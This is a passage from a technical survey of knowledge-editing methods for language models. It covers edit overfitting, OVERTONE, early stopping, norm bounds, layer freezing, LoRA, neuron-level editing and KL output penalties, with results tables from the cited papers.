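People use "overfitting" for two failures that need different remedies. In one, the model learns the new answer only for the original wording, so the edit doesn't carry over to paraphrases. In the other, the model gives the new answer after prompts where it doesn't belong.

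A good score on paraphrases is no evidence that an editing method avoids overfitting, and low overfitting is no evidence that its edits generalize. On Llama-2-7B, FT-L's main problem was poor generalization. It hardly raised the edit target's probability on the wrong questions, but it succeeded on only 21.5% of paraphrases, compared with 15.1% for the unedited model. Zhang and colleagues note that its low overfitting scores therefore mean little, because the model had barely learned the edit. Plain fine-tuning's main problem was overfitting. MEND had both problems on GPT-J. It succeeded on only 54% of paraphrases and raised the edit target's probability on questions about other subjects from 0.3% to 13.3%.

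Edits can also fail to carry over when a model is trained on longer texts. *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) reports that models trained on a passage often recall a fact from it only when the prompt includes the text that came before the fact.

Longer training can improve a model's answers to rephrased questions while making other answers worse. In *Mitigating Heterogeneous Token Overfitting in LLM Knowledge Editing*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tracked the loss on two kinds of questions while editing Llama-2-7B with LoRA. The loss on rephrased questions fell throughout training, but the loss on questions that required reasoning from the new fact fell at first, then rose well above its starting value. Tracking only rephrased questions would have missed this rise.

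### Common remedies on EVOKE

Zhang and colleagues found that the usual remedies for overfitting had limited effects. When they loosened the limit in FT-L, paraphrase success and overfitting both rose. Making many edits at once with MEMIT changed little, which they attribute to the fact that each edit still had very few training examples. Spreading MEMIT's changes over more layers reduced overfitting but slightly lowered paraphrase success.

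Adding paraphrases of the edit to MEMIT's optimisation worsened results on all four overfit tasks, plausibly because they added more examples in which the subject and relation lead to the edit target. Adding other facts about the same subject improved results on all four. The improvement on subject specificity is partly expected, because those extra facts had the same form as the test prompts.

Learn the Inference, a remedy for this overfitting, first adds the new fact to the unedited model's prompt, as in "Imagine that Microsoft is founded by Steve Jobs". It records how the model then represents the subject and what probabilities it gives to the next token. The edited model has to reproduce both without the added sentence, while still making the new answer probable. Unlike a one-hot target, which puts all the probability on the new answer, the recorded probabilities usually leave some for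 other tokens.

Combined with MEMIT on Llama-2-7B, this cut the edit target's average probability on subject questions from 39.1% to 9.1%, which is still about twelve times the unedited model's figure. It also lowered paraphrase success from 96.8% to 91.7%. Matching the output probabilities seems essential, since the ROME version without it did about as badly as ordinary ROME. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the same terms could work with fine-tuning, but tested them only with ROME and MEMIT.

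Another approach, *REACT* (Zhong, Liu et al., 2025), leaves the weights unchanged and shifts the model's internal activations toward the new fact, but only when a classifier labels the question as relevant to the edit. The paper reports less overfitting on nearly all of EVOKE's measures for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. This avoids the overfitting caused by training the weights on the new answer, but the result depends on how accurately the classifier identifies relevant questions.

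### Uneven overfitting within one answer

Some tokens in an answer are much easier to learn than others. Liu and colleagues use the example of changing the US president to Donald Trump. The model may need many training steps to learn "Donald", but it already assigns a high probability to "Trump" after "Donald". Ordinary training continues to raise the probability of both.

To measure overfitting, they compared the log-probability of each answer token with the log-probabilities that the unedited model had given to its own answers. They counted a token as overfitted once its log-probability exceeded that level. When half of the tokens had passed that level, the rest were still below it by widely varying amounts.

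Their remedy, OVERTONE, gives each token its own training target and its own stopping point. At every step, for each token of the answer, it does the following:

1. It computes the model's current probabilities, given the prompt and the correct preceding tokens.
2. It discards tokens whose logits are more than $n$ standard deviations below the highest one and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. Call the result $\pi_{\text{flt}}$.
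3. It mixes this distribution with the one-hot target $\delta$, which gives the correct token a probability of 1: $\pi_{\text{tar}}=\lambda\delta+(1-\lambda)\pi_{\text{flt}}$.
4. If the correct token isn't the most probable one in the mixture, it uses $\delta$ alone.
5. It computes the token's loss as $\max\big(D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{tar}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta),\,\epsilon\big)$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the model's current distribution. Once the divergence falls below $\epsilon$, the loss is constant and the token contributes no gradient.

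Liu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1, $n$ to 0.5 or 1, and $\epsilon$ to 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the editing method. The three tokens from before have probabilities of 0.05, 0.60 and 0.35. The mixture would still give the second token the highest probability, so training uses the one-hot target. Suppose the probabilities later reach 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 and all three tokens pass the filter. The mixture is then 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18. Its divergence from the model is only 0.005, so training on that token stops.

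The table shows single edits to Llama-2-7B-chat on zsRE. All five versions had a reliability of at least 99.7%. FT-M is a fine-tuning method that trains one layer.

| Method | Generalization | Portability | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 100.0% | 23.3% | 30.4% |
| LoRA with OVERTONE, no per-token stop | 99.8% | 26.6% | 41.1% |
| LoRA with full OVERTONE | 94.3% | 61.2% | 87.2% |
| FT-M | 99.3% | 54.3% | 93.0% |
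| FT-M with full OVERTONE | 96.8% | 57.1% | 96.5% |

Most of the gain for LoRA disappears without the per-token stop, because training then reaches the same endpoint as ordinary cross-entropy, only more slowly. If the filter removes nothing, the difference between the training target and the current prediction is $\lambda(\delta-\pi_\theta)$, which gives the cross-entropy gradient at a tenth of its strength. The mixture always gives the new answer slightly more probability than the model does, so training keeps raising that probability until something stops it.

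Training can also stop late. When the correct token leads every other token by more than $n$ standard deviations, the filter removes all the others and the target becomes one-hot again. Training on that token then continues until its probability exceeds $e^{-\epsilon}$, which is 0.99 for the setting used with FT-M and 0.95 for the one used with LoRA.

Liu and colleagues also prove that OVERTONE disturbs unrelated answers less than cross-entropy does, but the proof needs strong assumptions. It sets $\epsilon$ to zero, which removes the stop that accounted for most of the effect in the experiment. It also assumes that the gradients of unrelated answers point in uniformly random directions, but in the forgetting experiments described earlier, the damage was concentrated on particular facts.

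The benefit seems to depend on the number of edits. Liu and colleagues found that OVERTONE still raised FT-M's locality on zsRE from 54.1% to 72.4% after 100 sequential edits. Jeong and colleagues tested it with 3,000 CounterFact edits to one matrix of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where locality was 1.83% with OVERTONE and 1.87% with ordinary cross-entropy. They used their own implementation because no official one was public.

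### Stopping early

Early stopping normally ends training when the loss on held-out examples stops improving. A single edit has no held-out examples, so editors usually track how well the model produces the edit target. *MobiEdit* (2025), a method for editing models on phones, checks the model's answer at regular intervals, such as every 20 steps, and stops when the model produces the edit target with enough confidence.

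Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, stop even sooner. They create several versions of the edit prompt by putting random text before it, and end the optimisation once the target is the most probable token for every version. Unedited models gave known facts an average probability of 39% to 52%. A batch version of ROME raised edited facts to between 92% and 99% without early stopping, but only to between 47% and 61% with it, much closer to the probabilities of known facts.

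Stopping early also helped the model keep its earlier edits. After 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B with AlphaEdit, a variant of MEMIT designed to protect other knowledge, early stopping raised the share of edits on which the new answer was more probable than the old one from 72.7% to 88.4%, and the score on paraphrases from 63.4% to 82.1%. The neighborhood score rose less, from 52.9% to 56.5%. Each edit also took 39% to 76% less time, depending on the method and model. But all these methods use gradient descent only to find a target activation, then change the weights with a separate formula. The results may not carry over to fine-tuning, where every extra step changes the weights.

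The simplest version for fine-tuning is a loss threshold, which stops training when the average loss over the answer falls below $-\log\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the desired probability. For an answer of several tokens, this constrains only the geometric mean of their probabilities. With $\alpha = 0.85$, a two-token answer with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.73 meets the threshold, although the second token's probability is below 0.85. If one token is far below $\alpha$, training also keeps raising the probabilities of the others. Jeong and colleagues therefore apply the threshold to each token separately.

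Even the per-token threshold barely protected other answers by itself. In the test with 3,000 CounterFact edits, it raised locality from 1.87% to 2.02% and capability from 41.9% to 44.2%. Most CounterFact targets start with a very low probability, so raising thousands of them to 0.85 probably takes large weight changes even if training stops there.

The threshold mattered much more when Jeong and colleagues combined it with penalties on other changes in the model's outputs. With these penalties, lowering the threshold from 1.0 to 0.85 raised locality from 19.5% to 44.8% but reduced generalization from 62.4% to 47.4%. Below about 0.4, many edits failed altogether.

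Stopping early may make an edited fact easier to lose later, although the results from Gupta and colleagues suggest the opposite, at least when the later training consists of more edits. In *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Wen and Zhang (2025) tested ordinary fine-tuning instead. They trained each of 50 edits to GPT-2 XL until the loss fell below a threshold and every edit succeeded, then fine-tuned the edited models on unrelated data. Despite the low loss, the models forgot edited facts more often than facts they had learned in pretraining. Wen and Zhang didn't compare different thresholds, so their experiment can't show whether stopping sooner would have made the edits more fragile.

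## Limiting how far and which weights may move

A norm bound limits how far the weights can move, which early stopping does only indirectly. Freezing confines changes to chosen parts of the model. Norm bounds and freezing both date from the first papers on fact editing, and current editing methods still use versions of them.

### From a limit on losses to a limit on distance

In the ideal problem, the average loss on the unedited facts may rise by at most a small amount. Zhu and colleagues replaced that condition with a limit on the distance between the edited weights and the original ones:

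$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{x\in E} L(x;\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\theta-\theta_0\|\le\delta$$

Here $\delta$ is a distance, not an amount of loss. The constraint relies on continuity. If the weights stay close to their original values, so should the loss on every other text. Checking the new constraint takes one subtraction per weight and requires no list of unedited facts. But the constraint treats movement in every direction as equally harmful, whether or not it affects other facts.

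They tried two measures of distance. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ norm is the largest change in any single weight. If a training step takes the weights past the limit, a projection moves them back to the nearest permitted point. For L2, that means shrinking all the changes by the same factor:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta_0+(\theta-\theta_0)\,\min\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\|\theta-\theta_0\|_2},\,1\right)$$

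For L∞, it means clipping each weight separately:

$$\theta_j\leftarrow\theta_{0,j}+\min\big(\max(\theta_j-\theta_{0,j},\,-\delta),\,\delta\big)$$

With the L∞ version, the training loop is:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss on a batch of texts that state the edited facts.
2. Let Adam move each weight.
3. Clip each weight to within $\delta$ of its original value.
4. Return to step 1 with the next batch.

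Step 3 always measures from $\theta_0$, so no weight can end up further than $\delta$ from its starting point, however long the training lasts.

Suppose a model has three weights, $\delta$ is 0.002, and Adam has moved the weights by 0.003, −0.0015 and 0.001. The L2 length of this change is 0.0035, so the L2 projection multiplies each weight's change by 0.002/0.0035, or about 0.57.

| | First weight | Second weight | Third weight |
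|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5000 | −0.2000 | 0.1000 |
| After the Adam step | 0.5030 | −0.2015 | 0.1010 |
| After L∞ clipping | 0.5020 | −0.2015 | 0.1010 |
| After L2 projection | 0.5017 | −0.2009 | 0.1006 |

Clipping affects only the first weight, while the L2 projection pulls all three back toward their original values. But an L2 limit would let one weight move the full allowed distance if the others stayed still. Zhu and colleagues found that the L∞ limit gave consistently more stable results.

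### How much movement a bound permits

The total distance that a per-weight limit $\delta$ permits depends on how many weights may move, so a value of $\delta$ means little without that number. If all 110 million weights of BERT-Base move by 0.001, the L2 distance is $0.001\times\sqrt{110{,}000{,}000}$, or about 10.5. For one block of about seven million weights, it is about 2.7, and for a model with eight billion weights, about 89. A limit of 0.004 on one BERT block therefore permits roughly the same total distance as a limit of 0.001 on the whole model.

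Zhu and colleagues give results for three bounds on block 0 of the pretrained BERT-Base, with 32 changed facts. The last row repeats their result without a bound. Before any edits, the model answered 28.85% of the facts correctly.

| Bound per weight | Accuracy on changed facts | Accuracy on other facts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 15.63% | 27.78% |
| 0.002 | 58.13% | 23.51% |
| 0.004 | 71.25% | 17.69% |
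| None | 75.00% | 0.30% |

Removing the bound gains 3.75 points on the changed facts, but the model loses nearly everything else it knew. No setting in the table both makes the edits and preserves the other facts well. The tightest bound preserves the other facts mainly by preventing the edits, and with the loosest, the model loses almost 40% of its correct answers.

They chose $\delta$ by maximising the average of the two accuracies, which favours 0.004. That average gives 32 edits as much weight as the roughly 34,000 other facts in the test set. Raising $\delta$ from 0.002 to 0.004 gained about four edits but lost about 2,000 correct answers elsewhere, a trade-off few people would accept in practice.

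The results were better for a BERT-Base model first fine-tuned on the original facts. Training its last block with a bound changed 77.84% of the 32 facts and left 43.40% of the others correct, compared with 50.50% before the edits. Without a bound, only 1.12% of the others were correct after the edits.

### One block or all of them

Zhu and colleagues also applied the bound to all the blocks at once, and found that training only the first or last block could give better results than training the whole network. This is a little surprising, because for the same $\delta$, training all the blocks can reach any weights that training one block can. But they tuned $\delta$ separately for each choice of blocks, so a single block could have a looser limit. The edit loss also doesn't favor solutions that leave the other eleven blocks unchanged, even when such solutions exist.

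When they raised the number of edits from 32 to 2,048, accuracy fell, especially on the unedited facts. In the BERT-Base and BERT-Large models they had first fine-tuned on the original facts, the best single block to train shifted from the last to the first. With 512 edits to BERT-Base, bounded training of the last block left 14.71% of the unedited facts correct, and bounded training of the first left 21.06%. Both made about 70% of the intended edits. Zhu and colleagues suspect that a single block has too little capacity for so many edits. If so, the argument for freezing the other blocks weakens as edits accumulate.

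ALBERT, a relative of BERT, uses the same weights in every block, so training can't be limited to a single block. After 32 edits with bounded weight changes, its accuracy on other facts fell from 47.96% to 25.56%. BERT-Large's accuracy fell from 51.39% to 44.70% when only its last block was trained. This gap only roughly indicates how much more accuracy is lost by training every block, because the models differ and ALBERT's blocks share weights.

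A comparison within one model is more useful. FaE (Facts as Experts) adds a table of facts to BERT, along with weights that connect the table to the model's predictions. Zhu and colleagues first updated the table and then trained different parts of the model under a range of bounds. They reported the setting whose accuracy on changed facts came closest to 77.5%.

| Part trained | Accuracy on changed facts | Accuracy on other facts |
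|---|---|---|
| None (table updated only) | 46.88% | 60.38% |
| Extra weights only | 75.00% | 57.38% |
| Extra weights and a middle block | 78.12% | 45.22% |
| Extra weights and the last block | 81.25% | 41.06% |
| All parameters | 75.00% | 53.37% |

Training all the weights did more damage than training only the extra weights, but less than training the extra weights and one block. The rows also differ in edit accuracy and possibly in $\delta$, which may explain part of these differences in damage. Even so, training fewer weights didn't reliably protect the other facts.

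### Bounds and freezing in a two-by-two test

De Cao and colleagues tested the bound on single edits, training either all layers or only the first. In fact-checking, each edit flipped one true-or-false verdict of a BERT model. In question answering, the target of each edit was one of BART's runner-up answers, so these edits were easier than most CounterFact edits. Training stopped when the output changed or after 100 steps. They tried bounds from 0.00001 to 0.001 and kept the one with the highest sum of reliability and locality.

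Each cell gives reliability, then generalization, then locality. For question answering, the generalization figures are for machine-generated paraphrases.

| | No bound | L∞ bound |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering, all layers | 100.00 / 97.77 / 67.55 | 80.65 / 76.41 / 95.56 |
| Question answering, first layer | 98.68 / 89.86 / 91.43 | 81.44 / 72.63 / 92.86 |
| Fact-checking, all layers | 100.00 / 95.58 / 86.95 | 100.00 / 83.30 / 94.07 |
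| Fact-checking, first layer | 100.00 / 42.24 / 99.44 | 100.00 / 40.30 / 99.44 |

In question answering with all layers, the bound raised the share of retained answers from 67.55% to 95.56%, but about a fifth of the edits failed. Failed edits could inflate this share, because a model that hasn't learned an edit may have changed less. They can't explain much of the improvement, though, because even if every failed edit had left all other answers unchanged, the successful ones would still have retained about 94.5%.

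Freezing layers looks like the better choice for question answering. Training only the first layer, with no bound on how far its weights could move, retained 91.43% of the answers and made almost every edit. In fact-checking, the same restriction gave very high locality, but the edits carried over to only 42.24% of paraphrases, compared with 95.58% when all layers could change. The model gave the new verdict on one wording of a claim but usually kept the old verdict on other wordings.

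With the bound in place, freezing all but the first layer brought no clear benefit in question answering. Training all layers retained slightly more answers than training only the first (95.56% against 92.86%), with nearly the same reliability. In Zhu and colleagues' BERT results, by contrast, training a single block could do better than training the whole model, but they made at least 32 edits at once, while De Cao and colleagues made one.

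### Small changes that alter many answers

The main objection to norm bounds is that the distance between two sets of weights poorly predicts how much their outputs differ. As De Cao and colleagues argue, language models are highly non-linear, so a minimal change to the weights may completely change the output for many inputs.

Large effects are possible even without the non-linearity. In the first-order approximation, an L∞ bound guarantees only that an output $f$ changes by at most

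$$\delta\sum_j\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta_j}\right|$$

Suppose some logit has a slope of 0.0001 with respect to each of 110 million weights, and $\delta$ is 0.001. The bound allows every weight to move by $\delta$ in the direction that raises the logit, which would raise it by 11, enough to change almost any answer. The bound also allows the weights to move by $\delta$ in random directions, which would typically change the logit by about 0.001.

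De Cao and colleagues trained a second network to compute the weight changes for each edit, and limited the L2 size of those changes instead of their effect on other outputs. This method made 99.1% of the edits, but the edited models retained only 46.66% of their other answers in question answering and 45.10% of their other labels in fact-checking. Because fact-checking has only two labels, the average edit flipped more than half of the model's other verdicts. Bounded fine-tuning, a different method, retained 94% or more on both tasks when all layers could move. The second network learned its own directions of change, and may have learned small changes with large side effects. Limiting the L2 size of the changes is therefore not sufficient to protect other outputs, though a bound can still help ordinary gradient training.

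*RL's Razor* (2025) tested how well several measures of change predict how much a model forgets during fine-tuning. Three measures of weight change scored between 0.34 and 0.58, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. Models sometimes forgot after a small weight change and sometimes did not after a large one. The best predictor was a KL divergence between the outputs of the original and fine-tuned models. However, *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) points out that this finding came from a simple network on a task resembling handwritten-digit recognition. In its own tests on language models, KL divergence predicted forgetting in some settings but not in others. The edited model therefore still has to be tested directly, whether weight change or KL divergence is measured.

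### The FT-L baseline

Most later papers test the norm bound only through FT-L, a baseline for GPT-style models. FT-L applies an L∞ bound and trains only one layer's MLP (multilayer perceptron), the part of the layer that processes each token's representation separately.

In the CounterFact experiment on GPT-2 XL described earlier, a bound of 0.0005 raised the neighborhood score from 40.4% to 70.3%, and the new answer was still more probable than the old one for 99.1% of the edits. However, the bound lowered generalization from 87.9% to 48.7%. Adam's step size was also 0.0005, so its first step could move most of the layer's weights to the bound.

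FT-L does far worse in recent comparisons. Yang and colleagues, whose LocFT-BF method also trains part of a model, made 1,000 edits to each of three models with seven or eight billion parameters. When the models had to write out the edit target, FT-L's reliability was between 0% and 0.6% in every test. They attribute this to FT-L's loss, which covers only the last token of the target. If the target is "Sabastian Sawe" and each name is one token, the loss trains the model to produce "Sawe" but not the "Sabastian" that must come before it.

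Changing the loss fixes much of this. In March 2024, EasyEdit, a software library for knowledge editing, added FT-M, which also trains one MLP but applies the loss to the whole answer. On the 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with each edit trained to completion before the next, FT-M reached 75.3% reliability, while FT-L reached 0%.

FT-L's near-zero reliability is therefore weak evidence against norm bounds, especially for global fine-tuning, which FT-L doesn't test. FT-L's effect on capability is harder to dismiss. In the same experiment, Llama-3's average benchmark score fell from 57.3% to 15.0%, so the bound failed to protect the model even though the model hadn't learned the edits. This may be because changes accumulate across edits. If the bound for each edit is measured from the weights left by the previous one, 1,000 edits can move a weight by up to 1,000 times $\delta$.

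### Norm control in current editors

Recent work on norms mostly concerns long sequences of edits to a few matrices. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) reports that the norm of the edited matrix rose with the number of updates for every method tested, including localized fine-tuning. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) describes a feedback loop in editors that, like ROME, compute a value for each new fact and write it into a matrix. Larger weights lead to larger values, which in turn make the weights larger. The proposed remedy is to rescale each value before inserting it. On 1,000 unrelated factual prompts, the model's internal representations stayed close to the original ones with rescaling and drifted away without it.

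These papers track the norm of the weight matrix, not its distance from the original matrix. If two weights change from 3 and 4 to 4 and 3, their L2 norm is still 5, but they are about 1.4 away from where they started. A stable norm therefore rules out runaway growth but doesn't guarantee that the model's answers are unchanged.

Size limits can still matter a great deal. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) adds a norm constraint to MEMIT's objective and combines it with early stopping. The resulting editor, ENCORE, made 10,000 sequential edits without a loss in performance on other tasks. The same constraint helped much less with AlphaEdit and another MEMIT-like editor, EMMET. One reason may be that AlphaEdit's regularisation already controls the size of its updates. *FisherEdit* (2026) varied the strength of that regularisation. At 0.00001, the updates grew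 by many orders of magnitude as editing continued. At 0.0001 they showed large temporary spikes, and from 0.001 upwards they stayed bounded.

### Freezing as a constraint

A norm bound and freezing are two cases of the same constraint, in which each weight has its own limit:

$$|\theta_j-\theta_{0,j}|\le\delta_j$$

An L∞ bound gives every weight the same limit, whereas freezing sets the limit to zero for most weights and usually removes it for the rest. *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (2026) similarly describes freezing as a hard requirement of zero change. Fine-tuning changes a layer's activations partly through weights that serve the new task and partly through weights that serve general features, and freezing the second group removes its contribution to the change. But the paper argues that no subset of weights serves only the new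 task, so some interference remains.

Which weights to leave free is mostly an empirical question. *Where to Adapt Matters* (2026) fine-tuned each layer of Llama-3.2-1B separately on mathematics problems and found that the choice of layer affected both the new skill and the general abilities the model retained. Yang and colleagues ran a larger search for fact editing. They tested five sets of weights in each layer: the entire layer, its attention part, its MLP, the MLP's up-projection matrix alone, and the MLP's down-projection matrix alone. This gave 160 choices in Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers. They trained each one separately on 1,000 zsRE edits and repeated the search on Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

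Nearly every choice gave almost perfect reliability. It seems that a fact can be written almost anywhere in the model, so success at one location is no evidence that the model originally stored the fact there. The choice mattered much more for generalization and capability:

- Training an entire layer or a whole MLP gave better generalization than training one matrix, but capability was higher and more stable with one matrix.
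- Generalization was highest in early layers (roughly 3 to 8), fell in the middle, and had a smaller peak around layers 20 to 25.
- Capability also peaked in early and later layers, but the later layers did better.

Yang and colleagues prioritized capability, reasoning that extra training examples can improve generalization afterwards. They chose the down-projection in layer 22 for Llama-3, all of layer 23 for Mistral, and the down-projection in layer 6 for Qwen2.5. The exact position may not matter much. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, keeping the same layer number gave 78.8% generalization and 61.6% capability, while keeping the same relative depth gave 77.9% and 61.1%.

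Training only one matrix still leaves many weights free to change. The down-projection in one layer of Llama-3-8B has about 59 million weights, over eight times as many as an entire block of BERT-Base. Yang and colleagues also measured capability rather than locality, so their search can't show how many unrelated factual answers changed.

They left full-parameter fine-tuning out of the search because it gave poor results and damaged general abilities, but they report a later comparison of both methods in the same software, with 3,000 zsRE edits. Reliability was at least 95% in every case.

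| | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization, all parameters | 87.6% | 87.4% | 84.7% |
| Generalization, chosen location | 79.1% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Capability before editing | 57.3% | 44.8% | 58.5% |
| Capability, all parameters | 40.4% | 16.1% | 59.1% |
| Capability, chosen location | 56.0% | 41.4% | 60.8% |

With global fine-tuning, the models learned the edits well and applied them to more paraphrases, but capability collapsed in Mistral and fell by 17 points in Llama-3. Yang and colleagues conclude that full-parameter tuning is too destructive for practical use. Qwen2.5 is an exception, since it lost no capability on this dataset and about five points on CounterFact. The comparison also leaves out global fine-tuning with a norm bound, so it doesn't show how much of the damage a bound would have prevented.

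### Low-rank adapters

LoRA restricts the form of the weight change by adding the product of two thin trainable matrices, $BA$, to each frozen matrix $W$. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and a rank of 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

For an input activation $a$, the layer's output changes by $B(Aa)$. This change is zero if $a$ is perpendicular to all eight rows of $A$, but generally not otherwise, and the method doesn't limit how large $A$ and $B$ become. Even a low-rank change can alter outputs that should stay the same. In the two-key memory from earlier, the weight change $d\,k_1^\top$ had rank one, the lowest possible for a nonzero change, and still altered the value at the second key.

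Measured side effects vary widely between models. In *Precise Localization of Memories*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) made single edits with LoRA and measured locality, here meaning whether other facts about the same subject stayed the same. Every edit succeeded, but locality was 73.5% for Llama-2-7B, 25.7% for GPT-J and 17.5% for Llama-3-8B.

Tighter limits on the weight change can protect the model's capability but also keep it from learning the edits. Yang and colleagues tested two such methods on 1,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B, making several passes over the full set. AdaLoRA, which gives more rank to the matrices that seem to matter most, reached 90.5% reliability, but capability fell from 57.3% to 49.9%. RoseLoRA, which also requires the weight change to be sparse, left capability at 57.4% but made only 1.0% of the edits.

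### Choosing individual neurons

Pan and colleagues restrict the change much further. Their method, FiNE (Fine-grained Neuron-level Knowledge Editing), works on individual neurons in the MLPs. Each neuron has an activation, which depends on the input, and an output vector, which the layer adds to its result in proportion to that activation. FiNE edits a fact in four steps:

1. For each token of the old answer, it scores every neuron by multiplying the neuron's activation at the end of the prompt by the effect of its output vector on that token's logit.
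2. It selects the neurons with the highest scores, leaving out the last few layers.
3. It adds a trainable vector to the output vector of each selected neuron and freezes everything else.
4. It trains these vectors to produce the edit target, with one penalty for changed predictions within the prompt and another for repeating the target.

FiNE selects about 20 neurons for each fact. In Llama-2-7B, it changes about 97,000 weights, whereas ROME changes 45 million. One edit changes the citizenship of the actor Pooja Hegde from India to Terengganu, a Malaysian state. In GPT-J, the neuron with the highest score for "India" was in layer 17, and the tokens it promoted most included "Delhi", "Gujarat" and "Mumbai".

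The table shows single edits to Llama-2-7B. The third column shows test results for other names for the subject, and the last shows results for other facts about the same subject.

| Method | Reliability | Other names | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.7% | 72.2% | 49.1% |
| FiNE | 99.9% | 89.8% | 92.6% |
| FiNE with random neurons | 98.9% | 73.9% | 89.4% |
| FiNE without frozen layers | 99.3% | 89.9% | 75.5% |

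Editing random neurons gave almost the same locality as editing the selected ones. Finding where the model stores the fact therefore can't explain most of FiNE's advantage over ROME in locality, which probably comes from changing so few weights. Selecting the right neurons mainly helped the edit carry over to other names for the subject, though in Llama-3-8B it also raised locality from 84.1% to 90.5%.

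A neuron that promotes "Delhi" and "Mumbai" probably contributes to answers about many Indian people and places, so changing it could alter those answers too. These locality scores would mostly miss such changes, because only 0.9% of the dataset's locality prompts are about a subject other than the edited one. CounterFact's neighborhood prompts would test for them more directly.

In FiNE, freezing the last layers preserved locality more than penalizing changed predictions did. With those layers frozen, removing the penalty lowered locality in Llama-2 from 92.6% to 92.3%. When the last layers could also change, removing it lowered locality from 75.5% to 71.8%. Such a penalty may therefore be more useful when more of the model's weights can change, as in global fine-tuning. However, FiNE's penalty covers only predictions within the edit prompt, so this is weak evidence about penalties that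 use a wider sample of prompts.

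## Penalising changes in the model's outputs

Norm bounds and freezing protect other answers only indirectly. A more direct approach is to constrain the outputs, letting the weights change by any amount as long as the model's probabilities stay close to the original ones on a sample of inputs that the edit shouldn't affect. The idea predates fact editing, and *InstructReplay* (2026) traces it to Learning without Forgetting, a 2016 method in which a network learns a new task while imitating its old outputs on the new task's inputs.

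### From a constraint to a term in the loss

Let $S$ be a sample of unrelated inputs and $p_\theta(\cdot\,|\,x')$ the model's output distribution for input $x'$. The average drift on the sample is

$$C(\theta)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x'\in S}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\,|\,x')\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\,|\,x')\big)$$

and the editor minimises the edit loss subject to $C(\theta)\le m$, where the margin $m$ is the amount of drift it will accept. With an L∞ bound, training can simply clip each weight, but no such shortcut finds the nearest weights that satisfy a limit on KL divergence. De Cao and colleagues therefore used Lagrangian relaxation, which moves the constraint into the loss. Applied to the model's own weights, it gives

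$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \ L_{\text{edit}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\big(C(\theta)-m\big)$$

The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ sets how heavily drift is penalised. Training changes $\theta$ to lower the expression and $\lambda$ to raise it. Since the slope in $\lambda$ is $C(\theta)-m$, $\lambda$ rises while drift exceeds the margin and falls toward zero once drift is below it.

Many methods fix $\lambda$ in advance. The margin then adds only a constant, which can be dropped, so the loss becomes $L_{\text{edit}}+\lambda C$. This is easier to run, but it doesn't enforce a chosen limit on drift, because a large enough fall in the edit loss can offset any increase in drift.

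The penalty also has no effect on the first training step. The gradient of the KL divergence with respect to a token's logit is the token's probability under the edited model minus its probability under the original model, which is zero before the weights change. The penalty can therefore only reduce damage after it has begun.

In the two-key memory from earlier, plain gradient descent moved the weights from (5, 10) to (15, 10). This raised the value at $k_1=(1,0)$ to 15 as intended, but also raised the value at $k_2=(0.6,0.8)$ from 11 to 17. With a penalty on the squared change at $k_2$, gradient descent ends at (15, 2.5) instead. The value at $k_1$ is still 15, and the value at $k_2$ is $0.6\cdot 15+0.8\cdot 2.5=11$, as it was before the edit. The weights moved a distance of 12.5 instead of 10, so a norm bound would have favoured the solution with the side effect.

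### What the sample cannot protect

The same example also shows the penalty's main weakness, which is that protecting sampled answers can damage others outside the sample. A third key, $k_3=(0,1)$, is perpendicular to $k_1$, so the plain edit left its value at 10, but the penalised edit lowers it to 2.5. A memory with only two weights cannot avoid this. A language model has far more weights, but the penalty still does not directly protect anything outside $S$.

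Even on the sampled inputs, the penalty usually covers only part of the output, because a model that writes text can produce an unlimited number of answers and the penalty can't sum over all of them. De Cao and colleagues summed over the most probable answers that a search found. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) compared next-token probabilities only along the dataset's reference answer.

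The choice of inputs in the sample matters. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that a KL penalty on earlier training data preserves the old predictions while the model fits new data. In *Towards Continual Learning* (2026), the penalty covered only the responses that Qwen3-8B was learning, in finance and science tasks. A weak penalty left forgetting essentially unchanged, and a stronger one could reduce learning without restoring the lost abilities. That penalty also used the reverse divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\theta_0})$, which mainly penalises the new model for favouring outputs that were improbable under the old one, as newly learned answers often are.

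The strength of the penalty needs tuning too. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) varied it in LoRA fine-tuning. A strong penalty nearly eliminated forgetting, but it also prevented nearly all learning. A weight of 0.001 still reduced forgetting substantially and allowed slightly more learning than standard fine-tuning.

Neighboring facts are an obvious choice for the sample, since edits damage them most. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023) used KL divergence on neighboring prompts as a test, because CounterFact's scoring had missed side effects of ROME and MEMIT. An editor could train on such prompts, but would then need different prompts for testing.

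### Editors trained with an output penalty

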